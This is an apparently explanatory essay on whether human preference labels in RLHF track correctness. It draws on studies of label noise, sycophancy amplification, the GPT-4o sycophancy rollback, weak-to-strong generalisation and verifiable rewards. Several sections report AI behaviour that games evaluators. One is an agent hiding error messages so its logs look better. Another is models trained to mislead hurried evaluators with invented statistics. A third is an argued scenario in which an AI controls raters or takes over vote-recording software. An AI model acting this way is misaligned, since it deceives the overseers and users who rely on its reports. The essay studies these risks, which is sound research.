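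*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (uncertainty range 5 to 66) for its successor, Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

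The annotators in Hosking and colleagues' experiment had about 83 seconds to compare two outputs. Checking work usually takes less time than doing it, but even if it took a tenth of the time, an annotator would need about 2.4 hours to review two completions of a 12-hour task.

Reliable labels would also be more useful on such tasks. A model succeeds half the time on tasks at its time horizon. If its attempts were independent, half of all pairs of attempts would contain exactly one success, but attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the true share is lower. On the easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, the best model's four answers included both right and wrong ones only 0.4% of the time.

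When a task has an automatic check, METR can tell which attempts succeeded. An annotator comparing two programs without an adequate test has to find the fault by reading the code. METR (2026) expects models with longer horizons to fail in more complex ways, which would make each failure take more human labour to deal with.

### Hidden actions

Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watched videos of its attempts and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on a flat screen it seemed to be holding the ball. They knew what grasping a ball looks like. A second camera would have corrected them, but more evaluators watching from the same angle would have made the same mistake.

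Chatbot users often give a thumbs-up after seeing only the result, not any web pages the model read or commands it ran to produce it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what training on such feedback would favour. In one of its examples, an AI agent is asked to install software, and a person reads a log of its work. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

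The values below are invented. Suppose the person thinks that an empty log means a hidden failure with a probability of 20% and a skipped installation with a probability of 80%:

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the person reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | 10 | Success | 10 |
| It failed and the error is visible | −4 | An error | −4 |
| It failed and the agent hid the error | −5 | Nothing | −1 |
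| The agent skipped it | 0 | Nothing | −1 |

The person values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 95% of the time they would prefer an empty log to one with an error, even when the empty log hides the worse outcome.

Now suppose installations succeed half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible has an average true value of 3, and the person also sees it as worth 3. An agent that hides errors has an average true value of 2.5 but appears to be worth 4.5, so training favours hiding. To remove the incentive, the person would have to believe that more than 80% of empty logs concealed a failure.

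Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which the same events always produce the same observations. The apparent value of an agent's behaviour can be written as

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

If training with unlimited comparisons selects a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is, the selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. By the equation, it must then lead the person to overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better and people overestimate it more. They call it overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation at the expense of true value. For example, an agent might print a long log that nobody wants to read, because a suspicious person would otherwise assume it had done nothing. A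 policy may do both, and neither definition requires the agent to have any intent.

The problem comes from what the person believes about the missing part. Lang and colleagues point out that it would disappear if the person knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, though they consider this unrealistic. For example, someone who knew that the agent always hid its errors would read an empty log as a failure.

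More labels might not help. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so comparing logs can't show how much the person would mind errors being hidden. When Lang and colleagues built the person's exact beliefs into training, the agent learned the best action in three of four simulated cases, but they attributed one of those three successes to luck.

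Lang and Forré's experiments use a simulated person who follows the choice formula, in situations with only a few possible actions. The experiments show that the mechanism works as the mathematics predicts, but not how often it affects commercial chatbots. Lang and Forré do cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled real people who had limited time or competence to judge the models' answers and programs.

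### Advice with delayed outcomes

Preferences can stop tracking correctness on forecasting tasks, where annotators choose before the outcome is known. Suppose someone asks on Friday whether the sky will be blue for a picnic on Saturday, and one completion predicts blue sky while the other predicts cloud. An annotator choosing on Friday can't check which is right until Saturday, so the label records which forecast seemed more believable, or perhaps more welcome.

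Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version of a small Llama 3 model on preferences given at the end of each conversation, and another on preferences that took account of what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. A larger language model, not people, played the customers and supplied the preferences for both versions.

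Two hundred people recruited through Prolific then tried one version or the other. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products' features only by asking the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

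| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Usefulness was 1 for buying the cheapest product that met the requirement, less for a more expensive one that met it, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed to meet it. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the chatbot that helped people buy the right product. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with usefulness.

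Customers' ratings didn't track correctness because customers used the chatbot's own answers to predict how the purchase would turn out. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Such an exaggeration raises the customer's expectations, which raises the rating. Hindsight feedback removes that advantage by showing the evaluator an outcome before they give a preference. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome from the real product details, which the chatbot's claims can't change.

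The shop is an unusually clean test because the outcome is known within minutes and depends on one requirement. On other tasks, hindsight can also produce wrong labels. If a good forecaster gives a 90% chance of blue sky, one day in ten will be cloudy, and an annotator who judges only by a cloudy day will penalise a good forecast. The results of career or investment advice also depend on both skill and luck, and they take years to appear.

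Choosing a research direction is similar, and Newsroom America mentions it as an example of work whose success is slow to confirm. In one task of this general kind, METR had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own researchers to score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, although the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar". METR had to rely on expert opinion because it had no quick test of whether an evaluation works.

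### Taste, values and unclear prompts

No measurement can settle whether the sky is more beautiful at noon or at sunset, and an annotator who prefers noon hasn't made a mistake. Questions of value often also have a factual part. Someone deciding whether to move to a city with bluer skies can look up its hours of sunshine, but they can't look up whether the sunshine is worth leaving their friends for.

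Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

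The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and identified why people might have disagreed. One pair could have several causes. These were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several reasonable meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
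| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long. A person who likes short answers would still prefer the shorter one after checking every fact in both.

Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators would choose the introduction if they thought the user wanted a description, and the command prompt if they thought the user wanted a simulation. Either choice could be right given how the annotator understood the prompt. Annotators can divide in the same way over the brief and full answers to "What colour is the sky?"

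An annotator has made an error if learning more about the answers or the world would show that the choice was wrong by the annotator's own standards. Preferring a short answer, or reading an unclear prompt in a particular way, is not necessarily an error in this sense. An unclear prompt can be resolved by finding out what the user meant, but when a preference is a matter of taste, there may be nothing to correct.

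Errors still contributed to 14% of the pairs that divided annotators in one dataset and 24% in the other. One annotator may notice a false claim that another misses, or both may notice it and differ about how much it matters. Assigning causes to these disagreements also takes judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same examples separately, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

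Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed. One large reward model, Skywork, gave its preferred response an average 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 76% when most annotators had called the pair a tie. A developer may therefore read a large score gap as confidence that an answer is correct when it reflects a preference for lists.

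### Agreement and correctness

High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee accuracy, though it is a tempting substitute because developers can measure it without knowing the right answers. Suppose that each physician in the German study judges an answer correctly with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. Under the formula used earlier for people who judged the same pair twice, 84.1% agreement fits q = 0.91 and q = 0.09 equally well. Accuracy can fall below 50% on a question where most people share a misconception. Mistakes also needn't be independent. If every physician learned the same outdated guideline, they could agree on every answer it covers and be wrong each time.

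*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) makes the same point about language models as judges: "Panel agreement establishes reliability, not validity". In a sample of 50 answers, all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians when judging whether an answer showed appropriate uncertainty. Adding a fifth judge with the same leniency would have made the panel look more reliable without making its verdicts more accurate.

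In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated treatment recommendations from AI models and doctors. The reliability of their average rating ranged from 0.75 for instructions on how to take a medicine to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis, where 1 is perfect. If the average of five ratings has reliability R, a single expert's rating has reliability R / (5 − 4R), which is about 0.37 and 0.76 for these two items. A developer who collects one label per pair gets this single-rater reliability. Even the reliability of 0.93 for traditional diagnoses doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct, because people trained in the same tradition can agree on a diagnosis whether or not the treatment works.

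Low agreement can also mislead. The three physicians who compared simulated patients had a kappa of −0.06, slightly worse than chance, even though most of the preferences they expressed favoured the same program. When nearly all choices go one way, the level of agreement expected by chance is high, so a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers left out the 22 scenarios that the gastroenterologist had declined to decide.

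A near-even split can also occur when one answer is correct. In the invented vote on whether the sea or scattering makes the sky blue, 52 people wrongly chose the sea and 48 chose scattering. A vote on whether the sky is more beautiful at noon or at sunset might also split 52 to 48, and the labels would look identical even though neither answer to that question is wrong.

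## Does training average out wrong preferences or amplify them?

Training can average out wrong preferences or amplify them. Mistakes that fall on right and wrong answers alike tend to cancel out. But when slightly more than half of annotators prefer a wrong answer, as in the invented vote on why the sky is blue, training can produce a policy that gives the wrong answer almost every time.

### Random flips and shared mistakes

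Suppose every annotator chooses "The sky is blue" over "The sky is green", but a software fault flips some of the labels at random. If it flips a fraction f of them, the best-fitting score gap in favour of blue is ln((1 − f) / f):

| Share of labels flipped | Score gap | Predicted chance that annotators choose blue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Blue stays ahead until the fault flips half the labels. When it flips 30%, the reward model is less confident but still ranks the two answers correctly. Each label is less informative, though, so a developer would need roughly nine times as many labels at 30% as at 10% to be equally sure which answer was ahead.

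A developer can also collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority choice. If annotators make independent mistakes, the chance that the majority is right depends on how often each annotator is right:

| Annotators | Each is right 70% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

If 60% of annotators hold a misconception about a question, polling more of them makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. An average over many questions can hide this. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on 90% of answer pairs and 40% of the time on the other 10%. Replacing one label per pair with the majority vote of 101 would raise the overall share of correct labels from 67% to about 90%, but would lower the share on the harder pairs from 40% to 2%.

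The sea answer beat the scattering answer by 52 votes to 48, a margin that could easily be due to chance. But if 52% of all annotators really prefer the sea answer, it would win a majority of 10,000 labels more than 99.99% of the time, and no statistical test on those labels could show that it is false.

### An experiment with flipped labels

Wu, who swapped people's choices to see whether they would object, also tested what reward models would learn from flipped labels. Wu took the 160,800 training comparisons in the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, exchanged the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models on the results. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. The reward models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma, with 2 billion.

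As the share of flipped labels grew, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank. Wu estimates that it halved for DeBERTa when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and for Gemma when 32.6% were. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels. DeBERTa still agreed with more than 61% of the original labels when Wu flipped 30%, and fell to chance only at 50%.

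Wu treats the steady accuracy as a weakness of the usual test, because a developer watching only accuracy would miss the corruption. But steady accuracy is also what we would expect if random errors average out. By the Bradley–Terry formula, flipping 19% of the labels would halve a gap of 2.2 between two answers' scores without changing which answer was ahead, and a reward model trained on noisier labels should be less confident.

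With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it reversed its preference on about 11% of the test pairs. It must therefore have gone from agreeing with the human label to disagreeing on about 6% of pairs, and from disagreeing to agreeing on about 5%. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. The flips were unrelated to length, but they weakened the other patterns in the data, so the reward model relied more on length.

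The effect also depended on which labels Wu flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when Wu flipped half of all labels at random (44%). Wu's explanation is that close pairs disproportionately influence what the reward model learns.

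This is worrying because annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. But Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, whereas annotators who can barely tell two answers apart would label about half of those pairs correctly. The experiment therefore better represents annotators who share a bias on close pairs than annotators who guess.

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the selection helped, and when half were flipped it did no better than picking a response at random. Yet the flawed reward models' own scores for the selected responses kept rising as the number of samples grew, because adding samples can never lower the best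 score.

The judge in this test had learned from the same annotators' choices. If those annotators had shared a misconception, the judge would have learned it and scored the wrong answer highly. Wu therefore measured how much information about preferences the flipped labels destroyed, but could not measure how often the selected answers were true.

### How optimisation finds overrated answers

Suppose a policy explains the blue sky by scattering in 90% of its answers and by the sea in 10%. Suppose also that the reward model always scores the sea answer slightly higher. Best-of-N sampling will return the sea answer whenever it appears at least once in the sample:

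| Number of samples | Chance of returning the sea answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

The size of the score gap makes no difference here. If the reward model scored scattering slightly higher instead, the same procedure would remove almost every mention of the sea. Optimisation makes whichever answer the reward model scores highest more common, so it reduces errors on questions where that answer is true and increases them on questions where it is false.

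Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, though the size of the gap matters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the policy that would earn the highest possible reward after the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the notation used earlier, where β is the penalty's coefficient,

final odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((s(A) − s(B)) / β)

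The vote of 52 to 48 gives the sea explanation a reward lead of 0.08. Dividing this by InstructGPT's β of 0.02 gives an exponent of 4, so the odds grow by a factor of about 55. A policy that began by giving each explanation half the time would end by giving the sea explanation 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum and may stop well before it, but it can still turn a narrow majority among annotators into a large one in the policy.

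The starting model matters too. If it gave the sea explanation only once in 10,000 answers, the same training would raise that to about once in 200. Shapira and colleagues note more generally that amplification nearly disappears when a model already gives the right answer with high probability. A current model that reliably explains scattering would probably still do so after this training. The risk is greater on questions where the starting model's answers are mixed.

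Choosing the highest-scoring answer favors overrated ones, even when the scoring errors are random. Suppose each completion's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 64 completions will score about 3.3 points above average, but its true quality will be only about half that far above average.

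In a 2020 experiment on summarising text, Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty. As they weakened it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less. The most heavily optimised summaries contained oddities such as triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". People could see that these summaries were bad, but they would not have noticed the problem if the reward model had learned a mistake that they shared.

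### When agreement earns a higher score

Annotators may share a bias toward sycophantic answers, and Shapira and colleagues work out when training would amplify it. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Under light training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if correcting answers score higher on average.

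They then trace the scores back to annotators' choices. If those choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer is above zero. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. For example, if annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 10% of the time in the tenth, the log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.20 for the tenth. The average is about −0.04, so correction scores higher.

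The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

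Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on prompts where the reward models scored it higher than correction, and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so the bias is common but far from universal. The researchers also told the model whether to agree or to correct, and answers written under such instructions may differ from those a policy would produce without them.

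Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a separate annotator might not share the false belief. They didn't test this, but it is one reason to treat user feedback differently from paid annotation.

### The GPT-4o update and feedback from users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

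OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

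OpenAI's automated tests and small trials with real users went well before the release, but none of the automated tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision. The trials measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These overlap heavily with what the update had trained the model to optimise, so if users enjoy agreement, a model trained to agree will do well in such trials.

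This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about how much harm the thumbs data did. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published results from training the model without that data. It also says the data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users know what they meant by a question and may return after trying the advice, but they have no instructions to put truth first and may enjoy being flattered. Paid annotators can follow instructions and take time to check facts, but they often have to guess what the user wanted. The two roles can overlap. Anthropic's annotators in 2022 were paid but wrote the messages themselves, so they would also be vulnerable to the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe.

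### Did training teach models to mislead their evaluators?

A sycophantic answer appeals to the person reading it. More generally, training may make wrong answers harder to detect, even for people trying to catch them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing people's judgements of answers a model gave before and after training.

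They used two tasks. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelance website Upwork. They could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

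The researchers trained the reading model with either a general reward model, which had learned from votes on the Arena website, or a task-specific one, which had learned from people's judgements of arguments about passages. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest of a problem's tests. This stood in for a hurried human check, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

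Training barely improved correctness in any of the three versions, but the evaluators' judgements changed a good deal:

| Measure | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

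The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the task-specific version, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, more often than if they had guessed at random.

Training changed the model's outputs, not the evaluators' effort. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. Afterwards they were more consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set,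 while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. This improved correctness, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. Approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because this training did nothing to make the reading model's explanations more convincing. A developer who compared the two methods by approval alone would have picked the worse one.

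### What the re-examination found

Three researchers who had planned to build on work by Wen and colleagues examined its code and concluded that the setup was not standard practice, although Wen and colleagues present it that way. During training on the reading task, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the model usually could not have known the answer. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument, but never the story, so they could not check the argument against the text and could only score how convincing it sounded.

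When the three researchers repeated the original training with the general reward model, the score rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model settled on one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that can't see the evidence gains little from trying to be right, but it can still learn to argue well for whichever letter it picks.

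The researchers then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, and they also had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy now rose along with the score, from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%.

They also tried the new model with the old restrictions on the story. Accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy didn't return. So much of the gain in accuracy came from access to the story, but the pattern disappeared at least partly because of the new model or the added reasoning. The researchers had too little computing power to separate the effects of the model and the reasoning.

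Their check has other gaps. They retrained only one of the three versions, the reading model with the general reward model. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, though they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result. They also did not repeat the human study. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were.

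The original authors replied that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on full documents. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They still regard the deception as unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

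The reply about time is only partly convincing, because the evaluators in the human study had the story in front of them, and having three minutes with it is different from not having it at all. The paper also mentions neither restriction, so readers could not judge how realistic the setup was.

The human results still hold for these particular models. People with access to the evidence, and with money at stake, accepted many more wrong answers from the models after training. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and its estimate of the effect's size is no longer usable. It is better evidence for the narrower conclusion that a model can learn to persuade people without becoming more accurate if its reward depends on arguments that the reward model can't check. Something similar could happen whenever annotators judge a long report without opening its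 sources.

### Is shared rater error fatal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, gives errors in human ratings as one reason. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings must also predict their errors. In his view, an AI that learned the ratings perfectly and maximised them perfectly would kill the people who gave them. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, examines this argument.

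Tyre asks why a slightly wrong reward model would be catastrophic rather than just a little worse. Wentworth answers that small errors are harmless if the reward model is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are sometimes very far from what people want. Whenever the ratings differ from what people want during training, an AI gets more reward by pursuing the ratings. A much more capable AI could later find new ways to get high ratings, such as controlling what the raters see or taking over the software that records their votes.

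Tyre replies that training would penalize anything of that kind. An AI might also learn simple rules early, such as not hurting people, before it knew enough to model the rating process. Wentworth responds that an AI that understood its training could behave well in a simulated test because real raters were watching, but would lose that reason to behave well once it could control them. Tyre finds this coherent but isn't fully persuaded, partly because GPT-4 seemed to work more like a collection of overlapping habits than a planner pursuing a single goal.

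Much of their disagreement is about what kind of system training produces. Wentworth points out that Yudkowsky's claim is about an AI that maximises ratings, and doesn't address whether training on human judgements creates one. GPT-4o's sycophancy shows that training can move a model towards what raters like, but not that the model had high ratings as a goal or would have pursued them by any available means.

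Commenters on the dialogue add that when a score is the sum of true value and an independent error, the result depends on which of the two has more extreme values. Selecting for higher and higher scores keeps finding better outcomes if extremes are more common in the true value, but may find mostly errors if they are more common in the error. Another commenter objects that the error and the true value aren't independent in the cases that matter, because a score that tracks value on familiar examples may be unrelated to it on unfamiliar ones.

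A second forum discussion covered experiments with mislabelled images. Networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, because the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. This suggests that flawed ratings might do only modest damage as long as the right answer remains the most common. In a version with biased errors, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% once the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. These results match the arithmetic for the blue and green skies, but they provide little evidence about questions where most raters are wrong.

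Participants also disagreed about whether developers would notice such errors in time to fix them. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because users could see that something was wrong. If annotators, users and developers all believed that the sky reflects the sea, nobody would complain about a model that said so. This is a good reason to expect some errors to persist, though an error about the sky is far less serious than one that could lead to human extinction.

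### Can a strong model outgrow its weak labels?

A language model has usually been trained on the correct explanation of why the sky is blue before it is trained on any preference labels. It might therefore use the labels to infer what task the annotators intended, without copying all their mistakes. Researchers study this possibility by using a weak model in place of the annotators.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher. The usual measure is

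performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is how well the student would do if it learned from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half the gap.

In the second forum discussion, one participant roughly estimated how much of the remaining shortfall on the language tasks came from copying the teacher. The teacher was right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with it on about 90% of the questions it got right and 70% of those it got wrong. The student was therefore wrong on about 34% of questions, including 28% where it gave the teacher's wrong answer. Another participant objected that the student would have made some of those mistakes even with correct labels, because difficult questions are difficult for both models. Larger students also repeated fewer of the teacher's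 errors. But in a separate test where the errors were easy to predict, the student copied them much more.

Later methods have recovered more. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. The data came from chat preferences, so the task was close to what reward models do. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

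*Trust Functions* (2026) filters the labels instead. A small network uses the weak teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, and the student trains only on the labels predicted to be correct. Students trained this way did almost as well as students trained on correct labels, and could then serve as teachers for stronger students. A developer can't read a human annotator's internal activity like this, so filtering people's labels would need other evidence of who is likely to be right.

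More weak labels don't always help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* analyses simplified mathematical models of a student and teacher. Under some conditions, the student beats the teacher only if the number of labels stays within a certain range, and labels beyond that range make the student worse. Under other conditions, a sufficiently large student keeps improving with more labels.

These results suggest that a model need not inherit every mistake in its labels, but a weak model's errors may differ from the errors people share. Internet text contains many human misconceptions, so a strong model can learn both why the sky is blue and which wrong explanation people are likely to believe. The experiments also differ from RLHF because the students learned from a fixed set of labels. In RLHF, the policy keeps writing new answers and training keeps favouring the highest-scoring ones, so an error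 that a student might have ignored in the labels can still earn the policy a reward.

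## What can replace or supplement preferences when correctness matters?

As discussed earlier, check questions catch annotators who aren't paying attention, and hindsight feedback lets people judge advice after they know how it turned out. Neither helps much with an attentive annotator who believes that the sky reflects the sea. For questions that such annotators get wrong, a developer can score answers with a program, ask annotators narrower questions, help them check, interpret their labels more carefully, or use another AI model as the judge.

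### Automatic checks

A verifiable reward is a training score that a program computes without using human preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such rewards. For a maths problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. For code, it runs the submitted code against tests. For a formal proof, a proof checker verifies every step. Answers that pass score 1, and the rest score 0.

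In a common training method, the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the developers compare each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from the question. A confident tone or a neat list doesn't change the reward unless it affects the check. The check avoids errors caused by annotators' false beliefs, lack of time and reliance on style, but it only works on tasks where a program can test the result.

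Such checks can go far beyond what a reader could judge. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. An AI model wrote the proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

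Reading this proof at one line a second, without sleeping, would take 197 days. If annotators had compared it with a flawed proof, their choice would have reflected only the small part they had read, and a single false step elsewhere could have invalidated either proof.

Software settled the question in about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct after four checks:

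- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

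*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

The communities used several checkers because a checker is a program and can have faults, but an error in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such faults in 2026, and that the number found in Lean and other proof systems briefly spiked. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have also been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

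### What an automatic check can miss

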